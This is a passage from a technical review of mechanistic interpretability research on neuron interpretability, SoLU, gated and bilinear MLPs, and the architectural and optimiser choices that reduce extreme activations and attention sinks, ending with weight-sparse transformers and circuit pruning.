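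Models with SoLU alone performed like standard models that were 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Adding a LayerNorm directly after the activation function eliminated this loss. With up to 50 billion weights, models using SoLU and the extra LayerNorm performed like standard models at most 5% larger or smaller, and training slowed by less than 1%. Scores on most benchmarks were similar, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

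Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing whether the model used SoLU. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at text passages in which it was strongly active, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were rated interpretable, compared with about 35% in the standard models.

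In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons per model, that difference is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. The researchers did not know why the benefit shrank, but they suggested that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person can't recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so part of the gain came from the LayerNorm.

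### Whether SoLU neurons only look more interpretable

The added LayerNorm partly undoes what SoLU was meant to achieve. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, and the denominator of the softmax only changes that size, so the two together reduce to

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\left(x \odot e^{x}\right)$$

When LayerNorm follows SoLU, it can undo SoLU's suppression of weakly active neurons. For example, SoLU turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0), but LayerNorm maps both to (1, −1, 1, −1). A model can therefore spread a concept over many weakly active neurons, and LayerNorm will enlarge their outputs before the next weight matrix. This works best at tokens where no single neuron is strongly active, because one large value would keep the others small.

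The raters looked only at the strongest activations before this LayerNorm, so they would have missed such concepts. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some concepts easier to read but hides others more deeply. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition, since good performance seemed to depend on the hidden concepts. But the LayerNorm may also have improved performance by keeping activations at a suitable scale, which is why it was originally added.

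After publication, the researchers became more doubtful about their test, and they no longer consider it a good guide for choosing architectures. A neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may have several when weakly active, and this is more likely if the design favours clear strong activations. However, one of the three raters was less willing to ignore weak activations and found a larger advantage for SoLU, about 60% against 20%.

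In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the output scores directly (apart from the final normalisation), so researchers can compare the text that activates it with the tokens it promotes. Some SoLU neurons also passed this stricter check. One was active on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and its weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. In larger models, the researchers found neurons in early layers that put split words back together, and others that responded to the word "die" specifically in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. They had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP layers in standard models. These examples suggest that SoLU had a real effect on interpretability, but they don't show how much of the computation remained hidden.

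### Positive and negative activations of a gated neuron

In a SwiGLU neuron, the gate value and the second value it multiplies can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. The examples use a gate value of 3 or −1 and a second value of 10 or −10.

| Gate $g$ | Second value $u$ | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 28.6 | adds the output direction strongly |
| 3 | −10 | −28.6 | subtracts it strongly |
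| −1 | 10 | −2.7 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −10 | 2.7 | adds it weakly |

The sign of an activation has no meaning by itself. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's second input vector and its output vector would not change the model's behaviour, because the two changes cancel, but it would make every positive activation negative. A tool that shows only positive activations therefore shows an arbitrary half of what the neuron does.

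Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built *GLUScope*, a tool that shows text examples separately for each combination of signs. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded, for every neuron, how often each combination occurred and which texts gave the most extreme values. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that promotes the word "again", while both of its input vectors point away from "again". When the residual stream already leans towards "again", both values are negative and their product is positive, so the neuron strengthens the prediction.

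The examples matched this reading of the weights. When both values were negative, the neuron activated most strongly where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". This combination made up only 17% of cases. In 68%, the gate was positive and the second value negative, and the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". There was no visible pattern when both values were positive. Because a negative gate limits the activation to a small value, a tool that lists only the largest positive activations would have missed the neuron's clearest role.

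The effect of a neuron can also be easier to recognise than its causes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name. The neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open, so its contribution points in the opposite direction to its output vector.

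### The case that most neurons are already readable

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied famous examples of polysemantic neurons. Researchers had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He kept the network's size and data the same but added architectural improvements that later researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He then judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still confusing, which suggests that the design made the difference and not just better tools for examining neurons.

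He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. The superposition account predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that a neuron known for responding to both cats and cars detected a V shape common to both.

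His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clear poles. If whether one pole is clear were independent of whether the other is, about 81% of neurons would have two clear poles.

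Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as gradual generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

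Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when it is moved to most other layers. This is evidence against every layer using its own code, which the tuned lens might suggest because it needs a different translation for each layer. They also switched neurons off to study how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

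### Testing neuron descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested Goodfire's claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. At each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. If this holds more widely, it weakens the objection to the SoLU test, because the weak activations that the raters ignored would matter less.

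They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later neurons used its output, and grouped these pathways into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare additional mode for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

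- A second model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- When a simulation based on the description replaced a neuron that had been switched off, it repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

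The repair test is the most demanding because it measures whether a description is precise enough for the model to keep working, but it covered only strong activations. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since random text is rarely related to a neuron's topic. Passages that almost fit the description would be a harder test.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose each neuron using its description, the passages that activated it most and the tokens it promoted, which required no extra training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in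 fine-tuned models.

### Objections to the 2026 results

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with up to 35 billion weights, each needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total.

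| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person trying to explain everything a model does at one token would have to read far more neurons in a large model, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The rise in neuron count may be somewhat exaggerated, because larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9% increase in loss is smaller in absolute terms and a stricter limit for them. Arora and colleagues also trace circuits for single behaviours, and explaining one behaviour requires fewer neurons than preserving the model's predictions in general.

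The Goodfire figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Part of the clarity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts seemed selective because they received only certain kinds of token. The neurons looked almost as selective when the author sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The author had not yet tried this on the Goodfire model, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

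It is also unclear which kinds of text the results apply to. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, and proposes testing the descriptions on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on nonsense text, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training. Descriptions that work on ordinary web pages might fail on these inputs.

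Other researchers accept parts of the evidence but doubt its importance. *Media Monitor* reports three reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

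Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers may call a neuron monosemantic because its inputs are alike, because a short description fits it, or because it plays a single causal role. A neuron can meet one criterion but not another. For example, the "John" neuron has a consistent output, but its inputs are not alike. The SoLU raters judged whether inputs were alike, while the strongest results from 2026 concern outputs and causal roles, so the percentages are not comparable.

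There is also contrary evidence from vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an early image classifier. This may be consistent with Cammarata's account, since he attributes the confusing neurons in early networks to the networks' design. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that neurons are the best units in every architecture.

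The evidence from 2026 justifies looking at a model's own neurons before training an SAE, as long as the researcher examines both positive and negative activations and checks what each neuron adds to the output. There is not yet enough evidence to treat the neurons with clear descriptions as a full account of the model.

### Bilinear layers

A different approach is to choose an MLP that researchers can analyse from its weights alone. A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without SiLU, so each neuron simply multiplies two linear functions of its input. Each output coordinate $y_k$ is then exactly a quadratic function of the input $x$:

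$$y_k = x^\top B_k\,x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2$$

Here $B_k$ is a symmetric matrix built from the weights, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $v_j$. The same kind of formula approximates how SwiGLU produces spikes, but in a bilinear layer it holds for every input.

Take a neuron that multiplies a coordinate $x_1$ for "not" by a coordinate $x_2$ for "good". Its output can be rewritten as

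$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The output is large when both coordinates are large and zero when only one is present. A researcher can learn this from the two eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1) before scaling, without running the model on any text. If the gate used SiLU, the effect of one coordinate would depend on the gate's value at each token, and no fixed matrix could describe the neuron.

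Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. In image classifiers and small language models, they found that a few eigenvectors often captured most of what an output direction responded to. They used the weights to detect overfitting and to design small changes to images that made a classifier mislabel them. In a language model, they identified a circuit for negated sentiment, as in "not good". They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with layers that use standard activation functions.

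However, a researcher still has to know what the directions in the residual stream mean. Pearce and colleagues used SAE features for this in the language model, so their analysis depended partly on data. There are also too many interactions to study them all. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrices for all outputs of one layer have about 69 billion entries, so in practice a researcher has to choose a few output directions. Normalisation before the block also divides the quadratic expression by the square of the input's RMS, which researchers can't know from the weights.

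Bilinear neurons are not necessarily easier to read from text examples. Two negative values give as large a positive activation as two positive ones, so a neuron can respond at full strength to two opposite kinds of input. Bilinear neurons are easier to interpret from their weights, but this analysis is exact only if the model itself uses bilinear layers. SwiGLU approximates the bilinear formula only when the open gates are large and the closed ones contribute little.

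## Choosing normalisation, gating and optimiser to prevent extreme activations

As with bilinear layers, developers have to choose most remedies for extreme activations before pretraining. In controlled experiments, changes to normalisation or attention made the largest activation up to 40 times smaller without making the models worse at predicting text. Researchers have hardly tested whether such models are easier to interpret.

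### Changing one part of a 7B model at a time

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with seven billion weights from scratch, then repeated the training, changing the design or a setting each time. The table gives their main results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
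| Pre-norm with SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Attention with a gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 69% | 3,369 |

The query-key version of sandwich norm still normalises each block's output, but normalises only the queries and keys on the input side. DynamicTanh replaces each normalisation layer with a function that squashes every coordinate separately. The gated model multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a number between zero and one.

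Changing the MLP doesn't help much. GELU produced spikes almost as large as SwiGLU's. Replacing the MLP with a single linear layer cut the largest activation to 688 but raised the perplexity to 12.5. Replacing all MLPs with extra attention layers gave a largest activation of 637 and a perplexity of 10.8.

Adjusting ordinary training settings is not a good remedy either. Training at a quarter of the usual learning rate reduced the largest activation only to 1,447 and raised the perplexity to 11.8. Removing weight decay increased the largest activation to 12,275 and the perplexity to 10.4.

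Each design has only one reported figure, with no spread across random seeds, so small differences are weak evidence. Training the baseline on twice as many tokens raised its sink ratio from 46% to 63% and halved its largest activation to 1,848. Something other than the design could therefore explain the difference between the baseline's 46% and DynamicTanh's 61%, but the drops in largest activation to 92 and in sink ratio to 4.5% are too large to explain that way. It is also unclear how long the models trained, because the stated budget is 100 billion tokens but the listed 5,000 steps of two million tokens total only 10 billion. Both figures are far below the trillions of tokens used to train production models.

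### Why spikes and sinks come apart

A spike requires a block that can add a very large value to the residual stream. Pre-norm doesn't limit how much a block can add. Sandwich norm does, because it normalises the block's output, and no coordinate of a normalised vector with $d$ coordinates can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 coordinates and a learned scaling of 1, one block can add at most 64 to any coordinate, so a spike of 520 would need contributions from at least nine blocks or a larger learned scaling.

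A sink only requires a key that queries can easily tell apart from the others. A spike is one way to produce such a key, since normalisation turns a spiking token into a nearly constant vector. The DynamicTanh model must have found another way, because its function cannot produce such vectors:

$$\text{DynamicTanh}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no further scaling or shift, the vector $(3000, 3, -4, 5)$ becomes about $(1, 0.54, -0.66, 0.76)$. RMSNorm would have reduced the last three coordinates to almost zero. The model still used the first token as a sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not work out how.

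A sink also needs a head with enough dimensions to separate its key from the other keys. Reducing the size of each head from 128 to 8 dimensions cut the sink ratio from 46% to 4%, but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. Part of that rise came from having less total attention capacity, but small heads still worsened perplexity when total capacity was fixed. A model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions had a sink ratio of 11% and a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 52% and 10.1 for one with 16 heads of 256 dimensions.

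Sun, Canziani and colleagues take the query-key result as confirmation that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Without a normalisation layer in front of the values, a spike would enter them at full size, which could also lead training to suppress spikes. The V-scale models of Chen and Yao also had weaker spikes, although V-scale changes only the value vectors. V-scale slightly lowered the validation loss too, but only in small models.

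### Gated attention

A gate lets a head do nothing without a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants and got the best results from a gate placed after the weighted sum of values:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O\left(g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\right), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g\,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the block's normalised input at position $i$, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $g_i$ is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

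The models are mixtures of experts with 15 billion weights, of which about 2.5 billion are active per token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the largest activation is an average over layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| After the weighted sum, one per channel | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| After the weighted sum, one per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
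| On the value vectors, one per channel | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| After the weighted sum, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| After the weighted sum, limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate must be able to close almost completely and must depend on the token that is attending. A gate on the value vectors depends instead on the token being read, and it shrank the spikes much more than the sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that gates need to depend on context. In their 7B models, gates that ignored the input left a sink ratio of 41% to 44%, and gates that depended only on position left 41%. Each head also needs its own gate, since a single gate shared by all heads in a block left a sink ratio of 31%.

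The gates' extra weights don't explain the drop in perplexity. The per-channel gates add 201 million weights, but using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. The per-head gates add 1.6 million weights. Both kinds of gate slow the model by less than 2%.

A developer may also want gates for other reasons. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion weights, doubling the learning rate raised the perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens, models with gates scored 59 on a long-text benchmark, while those without scored 32. Before this extension, at 32,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal. Alibaba has since used gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

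An attention head with a single gate is easier to interpret than one with a gate per channel. A per-head gate multiplies the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$ by a single number, so the weights still show what the head moves. Per-channel gates turn the matrix into $W_O\,\text{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, which changes with every token. Perplexity is only 0.03 higher with per-head gates than with per-channel gates. With either kind, a researcher who attributes an output to earlier tokens has to hold the gates fixed, as with a normalisation divisor.

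### Learned sink terms and the choices in released models

Another way to let a head do nothing is to add a term to the denominator of softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $b$ is a number that each head learns. The term acts like an extra token with a score of $b$ and a value vector of zero. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, and the missing share shows how far the head is switched off. If $b$ is 3 and each of ten tokens has a score of 0, the real tokens share about a third of the attention.

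OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a learned term of this kind so that a head can attend to nothing, and DeepSeek-V4 also has one. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest version, softmax-1, in which $b$ is fixed at 0. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million weights, the first token received the most attention in 53% of cases with ordinary softmax and in 2% with softmax-1. Perplexity barely changed. But a sink term doesn't guarantee that a large model stops using its first token as an attention sink, since DeepSeek-V4 still does so.

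Other developers have changed the normalisation layers. Lingle's *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size* reports that Google's Gemma 3 normalises the input and output of every block as well as the queries and keys, and that Qwen 3 uses query-key norm. OLMo 2 also uses query-key norm and normalises each block's output instead of its input.

Developers usually add query-key norm to stabilise training. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, by He, Noci and colleagues, describes how attention scores can grow until each position attends to a single token, which destabilises training. Normalising queries and keys limits how large the scores can get. Easier interpretation is at most a side effect of these choices.

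### How Adam can create outlier dimensions

Changes to attention and normalisation mainly affect massive activations. Outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens, seem to depend more on the optimiser. Adam updates each weight $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with small gradients almost the same step size as weights with large ones.

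Adam scales each weight's gradient separately, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 0.1. Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, 1)$, because it divides each gradient by its own size. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(2.05, 2.19)$. Adam again steps along $(1, 1)$, but in the original axes this step is $(1.41, 0)$. Plain gradient descent would step along $(3, 0.1)$ in the original axes in both cases.

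The example shows that Adam can treat individual coordinates differently, but it doesn't explain why a few of them become so large. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the largest weights in their models were the ones connected to the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have enlarged those weights in particular. To compare optimisers, they trained models with softmax-1 and measured the kurtosis, which indicates how much a few extreme values dominate a vector. Kurtosis is about 3 if the coordinates are normally distributed and close to $d$ if a single coordinate dominates. Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, while gradient descent with momentum gave 5 but needed eight times as much training.

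OrthoAdam, an alternative to Adam, rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. Rotating back spreads an unusually large step in one rotated coordinate over many of the original ones. The table shows OrthoAdam's effect in GPT-2-style models with 130 million weights, alone and together with softmax-1.

| Optimiser and attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token |
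|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 7,018 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 4,285 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 318 |

Softmax-1 mainly reduced the extreme values at the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly reduced those at other tokens. This supports treating massive activations and outlier dimensions as separate problems. The two effects were less distinct in a Llama-style model of the same size, where OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect but the two changes together lowered the kurtosis at tokens after the first from 170 to 7.

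The learned scaling $\gamma$ in normalisation layers also matters, because it has one value per coordinate and so singles out the axes by itself. Kaul and colleagues instead used a single value for the whole vector. When they restored per-coordinate scaling in a model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the kurtosis rose from 3 to 381.

He et al. reached similar conclusions with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated axes derived from the gradients. In a pre-norm model with 125 million weights, switching to SOAP lowered their measure of kurtosis from 44 to 5 and the perplexity from 15.2 to 14.8. They report that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw the same kind of effect with random rotations. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to raise $\epsilon$. Once $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, every weight's step is roughly $\eta m/\epsilon$, as in plain gradient descent. In a 7B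 model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned noticeably more slowly.

### Pretraining without normalisation layers

He and colleagues also trained models without the usual normalisation layers. Post-norm did not prevent outliers in their tests, and neither did an RMSNorm without learned scaling. Their Outlier Protected block updates the residual stream by

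$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,F(h)$$

where $\beta$ is less than 1 and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of layers. This keeps the residual stream from growing too quickly. Query-key norm prevents the attention scores from growing too large, and an optional constant scales the input to the MLP's nonlinear function. Without some control on attention, training became unstable.

The block matched pre-norm's perplexity of 13.9 in models with 1.2 billion weights, and performed about as well as pre-norm when models of that size were trained on 90 billion tokens. A 7B model with the block also matched the loss of its pre-norm counterpart, and its kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with above 600 for pre-norm, but it trained on only six billion tokens.

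This measure of kurtosis does not distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions, because He et al. calculate each coordinate's RMS over many tokens before comparing coordinates. A value of 2,557 at one token in 128 gives a coordinate an RMS of at least 226, and so does a value of 226 at every token.

This block has a clear theoretical advantage for attribution. The 1.2B version also has no final normalisation layer, so each component's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly without freezing a divisor. The converted GPT-2 models gained this property only through fragile fine-tuning after pretraining. Query-key norm still leaves divisors inside the attention blocks, but they affect only how strongly a head attends to each position, not how its output adds to the residual stream.

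### Newer results with Muon

Muon is an optimiser that treats a weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling each weight separately. It breaks the gradient matrix (averaged over recent steps) into singular vectors and singular values, and then sets all the singular values to one:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\rightarrow\; UV^\top$$

If we rotate the residual stream with a matrix $Q$, the gradient becomes $QG$ and the step becomes $QUV^\top$, which is the same step in the rotated axes. So Muon should not favour particular coordinates.

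In practice, Muon alone is not enough to prevent extreme activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a normal distribution.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
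| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for all weights | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus two design changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

The two design changes are a normalisation layer with a single learned scale and an extra matrix that spreads outliers over many coordinates. The matrix sits next to the embedding and unembedding tables, and developers can merge it into them after training. With only one of the changes, the excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which was used. A model trained with both on a trillion tokens remained free of outliers, and training took only 2% longer than with Adam. The model still had attention sinks, so this recipe helps little with attention maps.

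Switching to Muon after pretraining is probably too late to prevent extreme activations. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuned models and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on only four of eight benchmarks, and the differences were small.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers in models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Muon gave the lowest ratio of largest to median activation, while Shampoo, a method closely related to SOAP, gave the highest. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found fewer outliers with an approximation of Shampoo. The results may differ because *Beyond Outliers* measured outliers at the end of the network, where most models have already cancelled their spikes. Its models also used query-key norm and OLMo 2's arrangement of normalisation layers.

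### Whether smaller outliers make a model easier to interpret

The experiments show that developers can greatly reduce extreme activations without raising perplexity, at least in models with up to seven billion weights and fairly short training runs. The benefit for interpretability is mostly an inference. He et al. mention it only as a possible implication, and the other pretraining studies measured perplexity, benchmark scores or how well a model performs after quantisation (storing its numbers at lower precision).

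Preventing extreme activations does not always improve quantisation, the main motive for much of this work. Vlassis and colleagues trained models to the same loss with different optimisers, then reduced weights and activations to four bits. At 1.5 billion weights, the Muon model's accuracy was 48%, compared with 63% for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 64% for Shampoo, the optimiser with the largest outliers. Park and colleagues got much better four-bit results from their full recipe, so small outliers can help, but outlier size alone is a poor predictor of four-bit accuracy.

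The evidence on interpretability is just as mixed. Gemma 2's top SAE features are unusually reproducible, but the model differs from others in many ways besides sandwich norm, so the norm may not be the cause. Register tokens did not improve a vision model's SAEs. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 helped direct attribution but not attribution patching.

The best single change for a new model currently looks like adding one gate per head to ordinary pre-norm. In the 7B experiments, this reduced the largest activation to 186 and the sink ratio to 6.4%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. The outputs of separate heads also still combine as a plain sum. Sandwich norm with query-key norm produces smaller spikes, but it leaves the sinks in place and makes the heads of a block share a divisor. How well gates work may still depend on other settings. In a 125-million-weight model with an earlier type of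 gated attention, He and colleagues saw kurtosis rise from 4.5 to 29 when they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

A direct test would train four versions of a model with at least a billion weights, each from several random seeds and on the same data:

| Version | Spikes | Sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | large | many |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | small | many |
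| One gate per head | small | few |
| Loss calculated only at positions with long contexts | large | few |

The last version is useful only as a control, and is based on the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without short contexts. The versions should be compared at equal prediction loss, so that a difference in general ability isn't mistaken for a difference in interpretability.

Researchers would then apply the same tools to every version. They would measure probe accuracy on held-out data, how closely attribution patching matches real patching, and the content error and reproducibility of SAE features. They should also train a few behaviours into each model and ask people who haven't been told what they are to identify them, because an SAE can score well without helping anyone understand the model.

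Researchers should run each test twice, first on raw activations and then after applying the easy fixes for ordinary models, such as dropping spiking tokens or bypassing PC1. If the new designs do better only on raw activations, they save some preparation, but researchers could find the same things in a pre-norm model. An advantage that remains after cleaning would be a much stronger reason to change how developers pretrain models.

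## Training weight-sparse and other models built for inspection

Preventing extreme activations makes a model easier to measure but does not simplify its computation. Some researchers have therefore trained models whose computation has fewer parts. In the most thorough work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero.

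### How training keeps most weights at zero

In an ordinary dense transformer, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron connects to only a few coordinates, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

Gao and colleagues start with a dense model. After each AdamW optimiser step, they keep the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They still calculate gradients for the zero weights, so a connection can return if an update makes it large enough. The same rule applies to biases and token embeddings.

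Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The researchers therefore treat individual coordinates as units of analysis.

Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 coordinates in the residual stream. Their training data was Python code generated by two other OpenAI models, some of it in a deliberately simple and repetitive style.

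### Pruning a model to the smallest circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The parts, called nodes, are single neurons, single channels of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and a block's reads from and writes to single coordinates of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Each node $i$ gets a learned number $\tau_i$ that determines whether it stays in the circuit:

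$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation on the pretraining data. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stays. The researchers then compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

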